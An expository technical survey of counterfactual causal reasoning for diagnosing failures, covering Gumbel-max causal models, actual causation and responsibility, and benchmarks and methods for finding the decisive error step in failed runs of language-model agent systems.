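More data cannot show which row is right, because each logged run uses only one speed. Repeating a simulation with the same random seed does not help either. Suppose the simulator draws a number between 0 and 1, and the fast robot slides if the number is below 0.5. If the slow robot slides when the number is below 0.1, the answer is 20%, but if it slides when the number is above 0.9, the answer is 0%. Both versions of the simulator reproduce the crash rates in the log, so the answer depends on which version the programmer wrote.

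The probability that slow driving would have prevented the crash is at least 80%, so the uncertainty hardly matters in this case. But for the three runs that crashed at low speed, the probability that a fast robot would also have crashed is P(F and S) / 0.1, which can be anything from 0% to 100%.

### The Gumbel-max model

To get a single answer, researchers have to assume how the outcomes are linked. They express the assumption in a *structural causal model*, which separates chance from the effect of the action:

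sₜ₊₁ = g(sₜ, aₜ, uₜ)

Here uₜ stands for all the randomness at step *t*, and the function *g* determines the next state once uₜ is known. An analyst first uses the logged outcome to infer which values of uₜ are plausible, then changes the action and recalculates the next state with those values.

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, show why the choice of *g* matters when there are more than two outcomes. In their example, the logged action leads to outcomes 1 to 4 with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and outcome 2 occurs. The alternative action has probabilities 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Two simple random-number programs reproduce these probabilities. When each program reuses its random number from the logged run, one changes the outcome to 3 and the other to 4.

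The change to outcome 3 is hard to believe, because the alternative action makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag exclude such cases with a condition called *counterfactual stability*. If outcome *i* occurred, the alternative action can change it to outcome *j* only if

p′ⱼ / pⱼ > p′ᵢ / pᵢ

where *p* and *p′* are the probabilities under the logged and the alternative action. In the example, only outcome 4 has become relatively more likely than outcome 2, so the result must be 2 or 4.

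The Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. It gives each possible outcome *j* a random number gⱼ from the Gumbel distribution, a standard skewed bell curve, and selects the outcome with the highest total:

outcome = arg max (log pⱼ + gⱼ)

Each outcome wins with its own probability pⱼ, so the model can reproduce any set of probabilities. To replay a step, the analyst keeps only the random numbers that produce the logged outcome, replaces *p* with *p′* and checks which outcome wins. In the four-outcome example, the outcome stays 2 about 77% of the time and changes to 4 about 23%.

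For the robot, sliding competes with not sliding. Let D be the random number for sliding minus the one for not sliding. The robot slides if

D > log((1 − p) / p)

where *p* is the probability of a slide. The threshold is 0 for fast driving (p = 0.5) and about 2.2 for slow driving (p = 0.1). Any luck that makes a slow robot slide therefore makes a fast one slide too. Of the 50% of cases in which D is above 0, a fifth also have D above 2.2, so the model's answer is 20%.

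With two outcomes, counterfactual stability alone gives this answer. Oberst and Sontag prove that it implies *monotonicity*, an older assumption in epidemiology that the action with the higher success rate never does worse given the same luck. With more outcomes, stability may allow several answers, and the Gumbel-max model selects one. Oberst and Sontag know of no other model that satisfies the condition and works for any set of probabilities, but they have not ruled one out. The assumption cannot be tested with data.

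This assumption changes which action was the last that could have prevented the three slow crashes. With fresh luck, it was the choice of speed. But the Gumbel-max model implies that a fast robot with the same luck would also have crashed in all three runs, so the last such action was the turn.

Other researchers calculate the range of possible answers instead of choosing one. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that this range is often very wide, or even 0% to 100%, and widens over several steps. If each of five chance events in a replay goes well with a probability between 20% and 100%, the chance that all five go well is between 0.03% and 100%. The paper narrows such ranges by adding two assumptions about the causal model.

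The probabilities may also be uncertain. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) calculates bounds for the Gumbel-max model when each transition probability is known only to lie within an interval. If the robot's 60 crossings were the only evidence about the ramp, the 95% intervals for the crash rates would be about 2–27% for slow driving and 31–69% for fast driving. The Gumbel-max answer of 20% is the slow rate divided by the fast rate, so with these intervals it could be anywhere from about 3% to 85%.

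Oberst and Sontag also show how a replay can be wrong because the model omits relevant variables. They simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, treated by a nearly optimal policy that took a random action 5% of the time. They then hid the patients' glucose levels and whether they had diabetes, built a model from the remaining data and used it to train a new policy. The new policy scored higher than the original on standard estimates, but fresh simulations showed that it was much worse.

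The counterfactual replays were just as optimistic overall, but they provided individual cases to check. About 10% of the patients had died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under the new policy. In one such case, the policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The model did not include glucose, so it had learned that patients usually go home when their other vital signs are normal and treatment stops. A doctor could find this error in the patient's chart, so the replays were useful for finding a fault in the model even though their predictions were wrong.

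### Searching for the smallest change

The methods described so far test an action the analyst already suspects. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez, 2021) instead searches for the best outcome a run could have had with at most *k* of its actions changed. It uses the Gumbel-max model to infer the random noise at each step from the log.

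Trying every combination would take too long, so they work backwards from the end. Let h(s, r, c) be the highest expected reward from state *s* with *r* steps left and at most *c* changes still allowed. If *a* is the logged action at that step, then h(s, r, c) is the larger of

R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′, r−1, c)

and, for the best other action a′,

R(s, a′) + Σ P(s′ | s, a′) h(s′, r−1, c−1)

The first expression is for keeping the logged action, and the second is for replacing it, which uses one of the permitted changes. P is the probability of the next state given the randomness inferred from the log. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of steps, actions and permitted changes, and to the square of the number of states.

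If the search can change only one action in the robot's failed run, changing the speed leaves a 20% risk of a crash, while changing the turn leaves none. The search therefore picks the turn, even though the choice of speed added more risk in the earlier calculations. This result depends on the rewards, and the search would pick the speed if a late delivery by the long route were 0.3 times as bad as a crash.

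The search repeats the logged actions wherever it makes no change, although a real system would react to its new situation. It also evaluates actions in hindsight, using chance outcomes that nobody could have known at the time. Tsirtsis and colleagues point out that even an optimal policy's actions can look suboptimal in retrospect.

The method was applied to the records of 73 people who had therapy for depression. The state was one of five levels of severity, and the action was the theme of the session, such as changing negative thoughts. With changes to the themes of up to three sessions, most patients would have improved only slightly, but the expected outcome rose by more than 3% for a fifth of the patients.

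Tsirtsis and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the therapists' choices were almost optimal. There may also have been too little data to reveal larger differences. Five severity levels and 11 themes make 55 combinations, and the researchers started with the same assumption for every theme about how severity changes after it.

For one patient, whose expected outcome improved by 9.5%, the suggested changes clustered around three sessions. In the first, when the patient began to get worse after an earlier recovery, the method often replaced work on negative thoughts with behavioural activation, in which patients plan helpful activities. A clinical psychology researcher found this sensible because patients with severe symptoms struggle to work on negative thoughts. Her view is encouraging, but it is only one researcher's opinion and concerns one patient.

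### When the but-for test fails

Every replay so far uses the *but-for test*, which counts an action as a cause if the failure would not have happened without it. The test can fail when a run contains more than one error.

Suppose a software agent sends a payment with the wrong account number and an expired authorisation, and either error is enough for the bank to reject it, a situation philosophers call *overdetermination*. If an engineer corrects only one error and replays the run, the payment still fails. An engineer who tests each error this way would conclude that neither caused the failure, although nothing else was wrong.

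*Pre-emption* occurs when one error causes the failure before another can. Suppose the robot has the wrong address, but it drives fast and crashes on the ramp before it gets there. Correcting the speed would not lead to a successful delivery, because the robot would take the parcel to a stranger. The but-for test therefore does not count the speed as a cause of the failure.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of *actual causation* for such cases in *Causes and Explanations*. Their definition applies the but-for test while holding some other facts fixed. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) illustrates the original definition with a forest fire that either lightning or an arsonist's match could have started. Without the match, the fire depends on the lightning, so the lightning is a cause. The match is a cause by the same argument, and so are both errors in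 the payment example.

Halpern later simplified the definition in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). A set of events is now a cause if three conditions hold:

- The events and the failure both happened.
- Changing the events would have prevented the failure, if some other facts had stayed as they actually were.
- No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

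An analyst may no longer imagine that the authorisation was valid, because it had in fact expired. The two errors together are therefore the cause of the rejected payment, and each is part of that cause. For the crash, the analyst can hold fixed the fact that the robot never handed the parcel to a stranger. With that fact fixed, driving slowly would have avoided both the crash and a wrong delivery, so the speed is a cause. Correcting the address would not have prevented the crash, so the wrong address is not a cause.

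This result requires a model that distinguishes a crash from a wrong delivery. Halpern makes the same point with a story about Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If the model records only who threw and whether the bottle broke, both throws count as causes. The model must also record whose rock hit the bottle to identify Suzy's throw as the only cause. Similarly, a failure log needs to record how the run failed.

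The definition remains disputed. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017), Dyrkolbotn argues that an analyst should treat a possible cause as pre-empted only if there is independent evidence for it. He concludes that the two main theories in the Halpern-Pearl tradition break this rule. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) still builds on the modified definition, adapting it to probabilistic models and using pre-emption and overdetermination as its two types of artificial test case.

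Causation is all or nothing, so Hana Chockler and Halpern added a *degree of responsibility*, 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the action. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one supporter's vote decided the result, so each supporter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each of the winner's supporters has a responsibility of 1. Each error in the rejected payment has a responsibility of 1/2.

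*Blame* also depends on what someone knew. Halpern's example is a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

### Dividing responsibility among several agents

When several agents act in turn, changing one agent's action can change what the others do next. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) studies this in a model where each agent sees only part of the situation.

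In one of their examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead, and the victim dies. Under the modified definition, the bodyguard's action is a cause of the death, because the victim would have lived if the antidote had been in the wine and the assassin had still poisoned the wine. But the assassin chose the wine only because the antidote was in the water, so nothing the bodyguard did could have changed the outcome.

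Triantafyllou and colleagues start with a smallest set of actions that would have to change to prevent the outcome. An action in this set is part of the cause if its agent would have had the same information in the changed run. Otherwise, it is a *contingency*, a further change needed to prevent the outcome. Changing the assassin's action is enough to prevent the victim's death, so the bodyguard is not a cause.

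They also changed how responsibility is calculated. In the earlier method, an agent's share for one cause is the number of its own actions in the cause, divided by the total number of actions in the cause and its contingency. The agent's responsibility is its highest share for any cause. For example, an assassin who poisons the water, but would otherwise have made an attempt later, has a responsibility of 1/2 because two actions would have to change. Without the backup plan, the assassin's responsibility would be 1.

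Triantafyllou and colleagues leave an agent's own contingencies out of the count, which removes this reward for planning more harm and gives the assassin 1 in both cases. They also average the shares across all the causes, with adjustable weights, instead of using only the highest share.

The robot could have one program that chooses the route and another that chooses the speed. If a slow robot would have avoided the crash with this run's luck, either program alone could have prevented it. The earlier method then gives each program a responsibility of 1, and an equally weighted average gives each 1/2. If a slow robot would also have crashed, both methods give the route program 1 and the speed program 0. The Gumbel-max model gives this second case a probability of 20%.

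Triantafyllou and colleagues compared the definitions on a card game in which two teams of two bid for prizes. They examined 250 games that one team had failed to win. Each player had six cards, so that team made 12 decisions per game. In at least half of these games, the modified definition counted two or more actions as causes although the agents' information would have changed. The but-for test did so for three or more actions. When this and a related problem were corrected, the largest combined change in the two agents' responsibilities in any game was 50–112%, depending on the method.

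The choice of weights also affects how responsibility is divided. In one drawn game, 19 different smallest sets of changes would each have turned the draw into a win. As the researchers took more details of these sets into account, most of the responsibility moved from one agent to the other. An organisation that assigns responsibility this way should therefore choose the method before looking at a particular failure.

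In the experiments, the researchers assumed they knew each agent's policy and the outcome of every chance event in the game, which an investigator rarely knows. They also searched every combination of up to four actions, which becomes too slow for longer runs. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) uses Monte Carlo tree search to focus on the most promising combinations.

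*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) starts from a single action and divides its effect on the outcome between the later actions of other agents and the responses of the environment. If an AI system and a clinician treat the same patient, for example, each of them and each of the patient's states gets a score for its share of the effect.

### Replays in practice

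The most direct use of replays is to rank a system's decisions. McNamee and Chockler (2021), in *Causal policy ranking*, score each decision by comparing the expected reward after the chosen action with the average after a random one:

C(s, a) = V(chosen action) − average V(random action)

For the robot, driving fast scores −0.5 − (−0.3) = −0.2. The turn onto the short route scores −0.15 if the robot then behaves as it usually does. Every steering command in the slide scores 0, because a random command leads to the same crash. By contrast, the slide ranked first by Ochiai score.

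The advantage was harder to show in practice. McNamee and Chockler tested their ranking on 20 small grid worlds where an agent must reach a goal without falling into lava. They built pruned policies, as Pouget and colleagues had, but used random actions as the default. The agent recovered its reward about as quickly with McNamee and Chockler's ranking as with the fault-localisation ranking. They acknowledge no overall improvement but consider their scores easier to interpret. The test measures which decisions a successful agent needs, so it does not show which ranking better explains failures.

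Engineers can also start many tests from one dangerous situation instead of waiting for the system to reach it. Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, find such situations with a search that plays the game without the trained agent. Whenever the search reaches an unsafe state, it goes back and tries another action. The points where it turns back mark states where some actions lead to danger and others do not. The researchers then start the trained agent near these states and see whether it survives.

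If the agent fails, the researchers collect examples of safe behaviour near that state, retrain the agent on them and run the tests again. In the video game Super Mario Bros. and in several grid worlds, this retraining fixed most of the unsafe behaviour they had found. Training the agent for longer without these examples did not make it safer. These results are evidence that the tests identified situations where better actions were available. They are weaker evidence about any single action, because retraining can change the agent's behaviour in many states.

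Tappler and colleagues deal with chance by repeating each action often enough during the search. With enough repetitions, the robot would slide on the ramp at either speed. If the search treated both speeds as unsafe, it would go back to the junction, as the worst-case version of backward reachability does.

Shen and colleagues also restarted language-model agents from intermediate steps of failed runs. Such replays are practical when the agent works on files in an isolated copy of a computer, because engineers can restore the files exactly. Engineers cannot take back an email or return a live website to an earlier state, so they have to simulate those parts of the environment, and the simulated responses may differ from the real ones.

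The AgentOps survey by Wang and colleagues gives a formal version of the test, taken from a benchmark called Who&When. Let f(σ) be 1 if a run σ succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let g(σ, i) be the same run with step *i* corrected. Step *i* is the error if

f(σ) = 0 and f(g(σ, i)) = 1

This definition applies the but-for test to one step, so it finds no error in the rejected payment, where two steps need correcting. It also assumes that a corrected run has only one possible outcome, but an agent may succeed on a second attempt without any correction. To apply the definition, engineers need to repeat the run with and without the correction and decide how large a difference in success rates counts as evidence of an error.

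## Finding the decisive error in long runs of language-model agents

Replaying a run with one step corrected is a good way to test whether that step caused the failure, but a language-model agent may take more than 100 steps before it fails. Testing each of 100 steps with 20 replays would take 2,000 runs to explain one failure. Many researchers therefore look for the error in the log itself, usually by having a language model read it.

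### The decisive error step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define what such a search should find. They apply the but-for test to one step: a mistake at step *t* is a decisive error if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. Everything before the step stays as it was, and the definition assumes that all later actions are correct. A run may contain several decisive errors, so the target is the earliest:

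t* = min { t : correcting the mistake at step t turns the failure into a success }

In the delivery robot's failed run, correcting the turn would send the robot along the long route, where it never crashes. Correcting the speed would also save the parcel nine times out of ten. The turn comes first, so it is the decisive error step, although the choice of speed was the last avoidable action and added more risk.

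This result depends on calling the turn a mistake. If the operator accepts a 10% risk of a crash in return for a shorter trip, the turn is a reasonable choice and the speed becomes the decisive error step. The counterfactual test can't show whether the turn was a mistake, because it assumes that everything after the correction goes well. If the action didn't also have to be a mistake, the test would nearly always select the first step, since an agent that starts again and does everything right will succeed at any task it can do.

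Other definitions differ in what happens after the correction. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the system carry on by itself. In the example of the rejected payment, suppose the agent first enters the wrong account number and later attaches the expired authorisation. If we assume all later actions are correct, fixing the account number is enough, so that step is the decisive error. But if the agent carries on by itself and attaches the expired authorisation again, the payment still fails. Fixing only the authorisation doesn't help either, because the account number is still wrong, so the run has no decisive error.

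In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) look for a *critical failure*, which they describe both as the first unrecoverable failure in the run and as the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover. The robot could have recovered from the turn by driving slowly, but it did not, so the turn fits only the second description.

### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The tasks are questions from GAIA and AssistantBench, two collections that test AI assistants on realistic problems such as finding information on the web. An algorithm assembled the agents for 126 of the runs, each with at most 10 steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system with five agents, and have 5 to 130 steps each.

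Three experts divided the logs among themselves. For each run they named the responsible agent and the decisive step, explained the mistake and noted whether they were sure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, depending on the expert, and discussed these until all three agreed. Each expert then checked another's work. The labelling took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per run.

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of having a language model find the error:

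- *All at once*: the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- *Step by step*: the model reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- *Binary search*: the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step remains.

Agent-level accuracy is the share of runs in which the model identifies the right agent, and step-level accuracy is the share in which it identifies the exact step. The table shows the published results for GPT-4o averaged over both kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the question.

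| Strategy | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The paper's abstract reports that "the best method" has 53.5% accuracy in finding the agent and 14.2% in finding the step, but the two figures come from different strategies. Reading the whole log at once worked best for finding the agent and worst for finding the step. Even 14.2% is only slightly better than chance. On the algorithm-generated runs, when the model did not have the correct answer, reading step by step found 15.3% of the errors, compared with 19.1% for random choice.

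Accuracy fell as the logs got longer and was close to zero for runs of 93 steps or more. A near miss can still save an engineer time, and on the hand-crafted runs, reading the whole log at once came within five steps of the labelled error 43% of the time. All three strategies also correctly identified the agent that most often caused failures across these runs, so a developer could learn which agent to improve first even though many individual diagnoses were wrong.

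### Checks, dependencies and repaired errors

AgentRx gives the model more evidence by first generating rules that the run should obey. Some rules come from the tool descriptions and the company's policy, if there is one, and apply to the whole run. Others come from earlier steps of the same run. In one example, a shopping agent looks up a product and tells the customer that 11 T-shirt options are available. AgentRx generates a rule that this number must match the tool's output, recounts the options and finds a different number.

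Each rule has a condition for when it applies and a test that the step passes or fails. A program runs tests such as counting, and a language model handles those that need interpretation. AgentRx lists every violation with the evidence for it. A second model reads the list with the log and picks the first step whose violation explains the failure. It may disregard a violation that seems harmless in context.

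Barke and colleagues report that this improved step-level accuracy by 75% on average over earlier work. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results. AgentRx averaged 23.1% across seven sets of failed runs, and five of the seven language models tested did better with a single direct question about the whole log than with AgentRx. A list of violations also helps only if the decisive error breaks a rule that somebody wrote or the program can generate. A rule about speed on wet surfaces would flag the robot's fast driving but not its turn.

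An error can also make later steps look wrong. If an agent copies a wrong figure into a spreadsheet, every calculation that uses it will be wrong, even if the agent does the arithmetic correctly. Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FALAT*, try to separate the source of an error from the steps that pass it on. Their method works in four stages:

1. It describes how the agents should solve the task, using the task, the agents' roles, the tools and the wrong final answer. It leaves out the intermediate steps, so that the agents' own mistaken assumptions don't influence the description. It then summarises the log at several levels of detail and marks suspicious steps.
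2. It labels how each suspicious step relates to later ones. A later step may build on the earlier one, repeat it, correct it, ignore it or introduce a new error. The method drops steps whose effects never reach the final answer.
3. It keeps up to three candidates and assesses, for each, whether correcting it would lead to the expected answer.
4. It examines the steps next to the chosen one, in case the error began slightly earlier or later.

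FALAT found the labelled step in 46.0% of the algorithm-generated runs and 29.1% of the hand-crafted ones. CHIEF, an earlier method that also maps causes within a run, scored 37.3% and 17.0% on the same runs. Rafi and colleagues define the target as the smallest set of steps whose correction would be enough. This definition covers the rejected payment, where two steps need correcting, but their tests use the benchmark's labels, which mark only one step per run.

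TRAJDEBUG focuses on what happens to each error after it occurs. In a preliminary study, three annotators marked every error in 50 failed runs and found 381, or between seven and eight per run. One error per run counted as critical. The agents later repaired 205 of the other 331, while 104 persisted to the end and 22 remained uncorrected but had no effect. In one of those 22, an agent counted four search results as two but never used the number. An analyst who blamed the first error in each log would therefore often choose one that the agent later fixed.

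To record an error, TRAJDEBUG must quote both the mistaken statement or action and the text it contradicts, such as an instruction or a tool's reply. This prevents the model from reporting errors without evidence. The method then groups repeated signs of the same error and checks whether the agent corrected it and whether it had a lasting effect. A lasting effect can be an irreversible action, a wrong value that remains at the end, or a repair that took more than half the run. Errors with a lasting effect remain candidates even if the agent eventually corrected them. A language model then chooses the decisive error from the candidates, because the earliest one isn't always the one that caused the failure.

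Averaged over the seven sets of runs, TRAJDEBUG found 34.1% of the labelled steps, compared with 31.3% for the best model when asked directly. On long coding tasks, which averaged 120 steps, the figures were 24.4% and 17.4%, a difference of six runs out of 86. On 400 customer-service tasks, the difference was one run.

### Learning without labelled steps

Labelling failed runs takes expert time, whereas successful runs need no step labels. Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, therefore train a model called OAT on successful runs alone. A language model turns each step into a list of numbers, its hidden state hₜ. OAT learns how these numbers usually change over a successful run. For a failed run, it compares each hidden state with the one it would expect, ĥₜ, and calculates an anomaly score:

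eₜ = ‖hₜ − ĥₜ‖²

Steps that score above a threshold are suspected errors. One way to set the threshold is to score successful runs that OAT has not trained on and choose a level that few of their steps exceed.

OAT needed only 100 successful runs for training and was 200 to 5,000 times faster than methods that prompt a language model. Yeh and colleagues report F1 scores 20% higher than those methods on familiar tasks and 7% higher on unfamiliar ones. These scores compare sets of steps because Yeh and colleagues' definition allows several errors to contribute to a failure.

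OAT does much worse when it has to name one step. In Jin and colleagues' tests on Who&When, its highest-scoring step was the labelled one in 9.7% of algorithm-generated runs and 5.2% of hand-crafted ones, compared with 16.4% and 5.8% for random choice. This may be because an error's consequence can be more unusual than the error itself. The robot's 82 successful runs, for example, include 15 fast crossings but no slides. A model trained only on these runs would rate driving fast as somewhat unusual and the slide as completely unfamiliar, so the slide would look more suspicious than the earlier choice to drive fast.

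In one Who&When run, an early wrong click takes the agent to an irrelevant page, and its later attempts to recover look worse than the click. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) call this problem *downstream contamination* in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*. Their method, SOAP, learns from failed runs in which nobody has marked the error, and assumes that most steps in these runs are ordinary. It calculates the main directions in which the hidden states of all the steps vary, then selects a band of these directions. Steps that fit this band poorly get a high base score S.

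SOAP then passes part of each later step's score back to the steps it depends on. It estimates dependence from attention, the weights with which a language model draws on earlier text as it reads. If wᵢₜ is the dependence of step *t* on step *i*, the new score is

S̃ᵢ = Sᵢ + γBᵢ, where Bᵢ = Σ wᵢₜSₜ / Σ wᵢₜ

Both sums cover the steps after *i*, and γ is between 0 and 1. Suppose a wrong click has a base score of 3 and a later failed retry has a base score of 5. If the retry is the only later step that depends on the click and γ is 0.5, the click's score rises to 3 + 0.5 × 5 = 5.5. The retry is the last step of the run, so its score stays at 5, and SOAP now selects the click.

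SOAP found 47.6% of the labelled steps in algorithm-generated runs and 34.5% in hand-crafted ones. It calculates the directions without labels, but Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used labels from a fifth of the runs to choose the band, the attention layers and γ. A developer without labels would have to choose these settings another way, perhaps with worse results.

The training of the language model itself may also supply a score. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, compare a model after reinforcement learning, π*, with the reference version from which that training started, π_ref. They prove that if training reached its optimum, the advantage of an action is

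A(s, a) = β log [π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)]

where β measures how strongly training kept the model close to the reference version. An action that became less likely during training gets a negative score. On Who&When, this score came close to the step-level accuracy of a method trained for the purpose. Real training doesn't reach the optimum, however, and the score will repeat any misjudgement that the model learned.

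### What the models' internal states contain

A language model may process evidence of an error without mentioning it in its answer. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, looked for such evidence in seven small open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They used a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that gives each step a score:

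s(x) = w · x + b

Here *x* is the standardised hidden state at the end of the step. The researchers trained the weights *w* and *b* on labelled runs and, in each test run, chose the step with the highest score.

The probes beat the best of three prompting strategies for every model on both parts of Who&When. In algorithm-generated runs, the probes found 37% to 48% of the errors, compared with 11% to 24% for the best prompts. In hand-crafted runs, the probes found 18% to 29%, compared with 4% to 18% for the best prompts. Zheng and colleagues call this difference a "knows-but-won't-say gap".

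The evidence does not fully support that description. The probes learned from the benchmark's own labels, which the prompted models did not have. A probe could learn, for example, that a particular agent often makes the decisive error, or that the error tends to come early. The study reports no comparison with a classifier that receives only each step's position and agent, which would show how much the hidden states add.

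A second experiment gives stronger support. The researchers identified one group of attention heads, which are small components of the model, that tended to focus on the labelled step, and another group that most influenced the model's answer. In the test runs, they took a vote among the first group and used the result to steer the second. This method, called *grafting*, also beat the best prompt in all 14 combinations of model and dataset. The first group therefore carried information that the model's answer had not used, though the researchers still needed labels to find that group.

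Jin and colleagues were more cautious about raw hidden states. They used the silhouette index to measure how well labelled errors separate from other steps. The index runs from −1 to 1 and is near 0 when two groups overlap. The best unprocessed representation scored 0.17 on the hand-crafted runs and 0.03 on the algorithm-generated ones. They then trained a network, ReCast, to convert hidden states into representations for this task, using 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful runs from a separate dataset. Its representations scored 0.59 and 0.29.

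The two studies are compatible. The silhouette index compares distances across all the numbers in a hidden state, most of which describe things such as the topic or the tool in use. A probe can instead use a single direction in which errors differ slightly from other steps. The hidden state may therefore contain information about errors that is too weak to show up in the overall distances.

### Accuracy since 2025

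The table compares step-level accuracy on the two parts of Who&When. The 2025 figures are for GPT-4o without the correct answers to the questions.

| Method | Reported by | Algorithm-generated runs | Hand-crafted runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, step by step | Zhang and colleagues | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| AgentRx | Qi and colleagues | 41.3% | 25.9% |
| FALAT | Rafi and colleagues | 46.0% | 29.1% |
| TRAJDEBUG | Qi and colleagues | 48.4% | 22.4% |
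| ReCast | Jin and colleagues | 45.4% | 33.3% |
| SOAP | Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | 47.6% | 34.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, direct prompt | Qi and colleagues | 46.8% | 27.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, direct prompt | Zheng and colleagues | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, direct prompt | Zheng and colleagues | 52.4% | 35.7% |

The highest figure in each column comes from a recent general-purpose model with an ordinary prompt, so much of the progress since 2025 may be due to better models rather than better methods. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, each of the five commercial models found between 43% and 52% of the errors in algorithm-generated runs, while the small models found 8% to 22% with the same kind of prompt. Zheng and colleagues argue that accuracy does not rise consistently with a model's size or capability, but their results support this only among the small models.

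The rows are not a fair ranking because the underlying models and test runs differ. FALAT's two figures appear to come from different language models, and SOAP's test set is half the benchmark. Zheng and colleagues' percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 and 28 runs, so the 39.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 would be 11 of 28 runs. The 95% confidence interval for that result is about 24% to 58%, which includes every hand-crafted result in the table except GPT-4o's and TRAJDEBUG's 22.4%, which is just below it.

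Results can be much higher on other benchmarks. ReCast found 91.4% of the labelled steps in Who&When Pro, a larger successor, after training on other runs from the same benchmark. The new benchmark is easier, which explains part of the difference. A general-purpose model that read the logs step by step found 64% of the errors in Who&When Pro, compared with 32% in the original algorithm-generated runs. Training on similar runs probably also helped. A developer whose agents differ from those in the training data should expect results closer to those in the table.

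### Are the labels right?

All these percentages measure agreement with human labels, and annotators often agree with one another. When Barke and colleagues had three people label the same 30 runs, the average kappa was 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In Qi and colleagues' benchmark, kappa was 0.91 for customer-service runs but only 0.67 for the longer coding runs, where an analyst would need the most help.

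Agreement also doesn't prove that a label is correct, since annotators who follow the same guidelines can make the same mistake. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 Who&When runs on GAIA questions and considered 14 of the labels uncertain. For seven of those 14, they found no clear error at the labelled step. If those seven labels are wrong, a method that always found the true error would score at most 76% on the 29 runs.

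In nine of the uncertain cases, the agents had made several attempts at the task. In one run with four attempts, the agents scrolled to look for a web page in the first and used a calendar in the second. Each attempt failed for its own reason, so no single step explains the whole run. In five cases, two agents shared the fault. For example, a coordinating agent told a browsing agent to click a control that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. Some cases had more than one of these difficulties.

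These doubts affect the scores. GPT-5 matched 53% of the labels that Ma and colleagues considered certain but only 7% of the uncertain ones, while GPT-4o matched 44% and 24%. The exact percentages are unreliable with so few runs, but a method may lose points for disagreeing with a doubtful label. Changing the prompt also raised GPT-4o's accuracy on hand-crafted runs from 6% to 24%, when Ma and colleagues numbered the steps in the log and added a short version of the annotators' guidelines. Some of its earlier failures may have come from miscounting steps.

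Barke and colleagues describe another disputed label. The Who&When label places the decisive error at a step where a browsing agent failed, but the coordinating agent recovered by giving the work to an agent that reads files. The run became unrecoverable only later, when an agent invented a file path.

With a single label, every other answer also counts as wrong, even one that would lead to an equally good repair. If a benchmark labels the robot's turn as the decisive error, a method that selects the robot's speed gets no credit, although driving slowly would have saved the parcel 90% of the time.

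The experts who labelled Who&When judged from the logs whether a correction would have rescued the run. The labelling procedure did not include rerunning the task with the correction, which would have checked the label directly. Yeh and colleagues point out that annotators have neither a replacement action that is guaranteed to be correct nor a way to regenerate the rest of the run. They therefore ask only whether a step was wrong, remained uncorrected and contributed to the failure. This is easier to judge, but it does not establish that fixing the step would have been enough to rescue the run.

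DoVer tests its diagnoses by running the corrected task. It divides a log into attempts, proposes an error in each, rewrites the coordinating agent's plan or instruction at that point and lets the system continue. This rescued 28% of the failed runs on GAIA questions and 18% on AssistantBench. With different agents and a set of mathematics problems, it rescued 49%. On GAIA and AssistantBench, the reruns confirmed or refuted 30% to 60% of the proposed errors. The rest remained undecided, sometimes because an agent did not carry out the new instruction.

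These reruns show that several different corrections can each make the same failed run succeed. They do not confirm the Who&When labels, because they tested DoVer's own proposals. A successful rerun is also weaker evidence if the agent might have succeeded on a second attempt without any correction.

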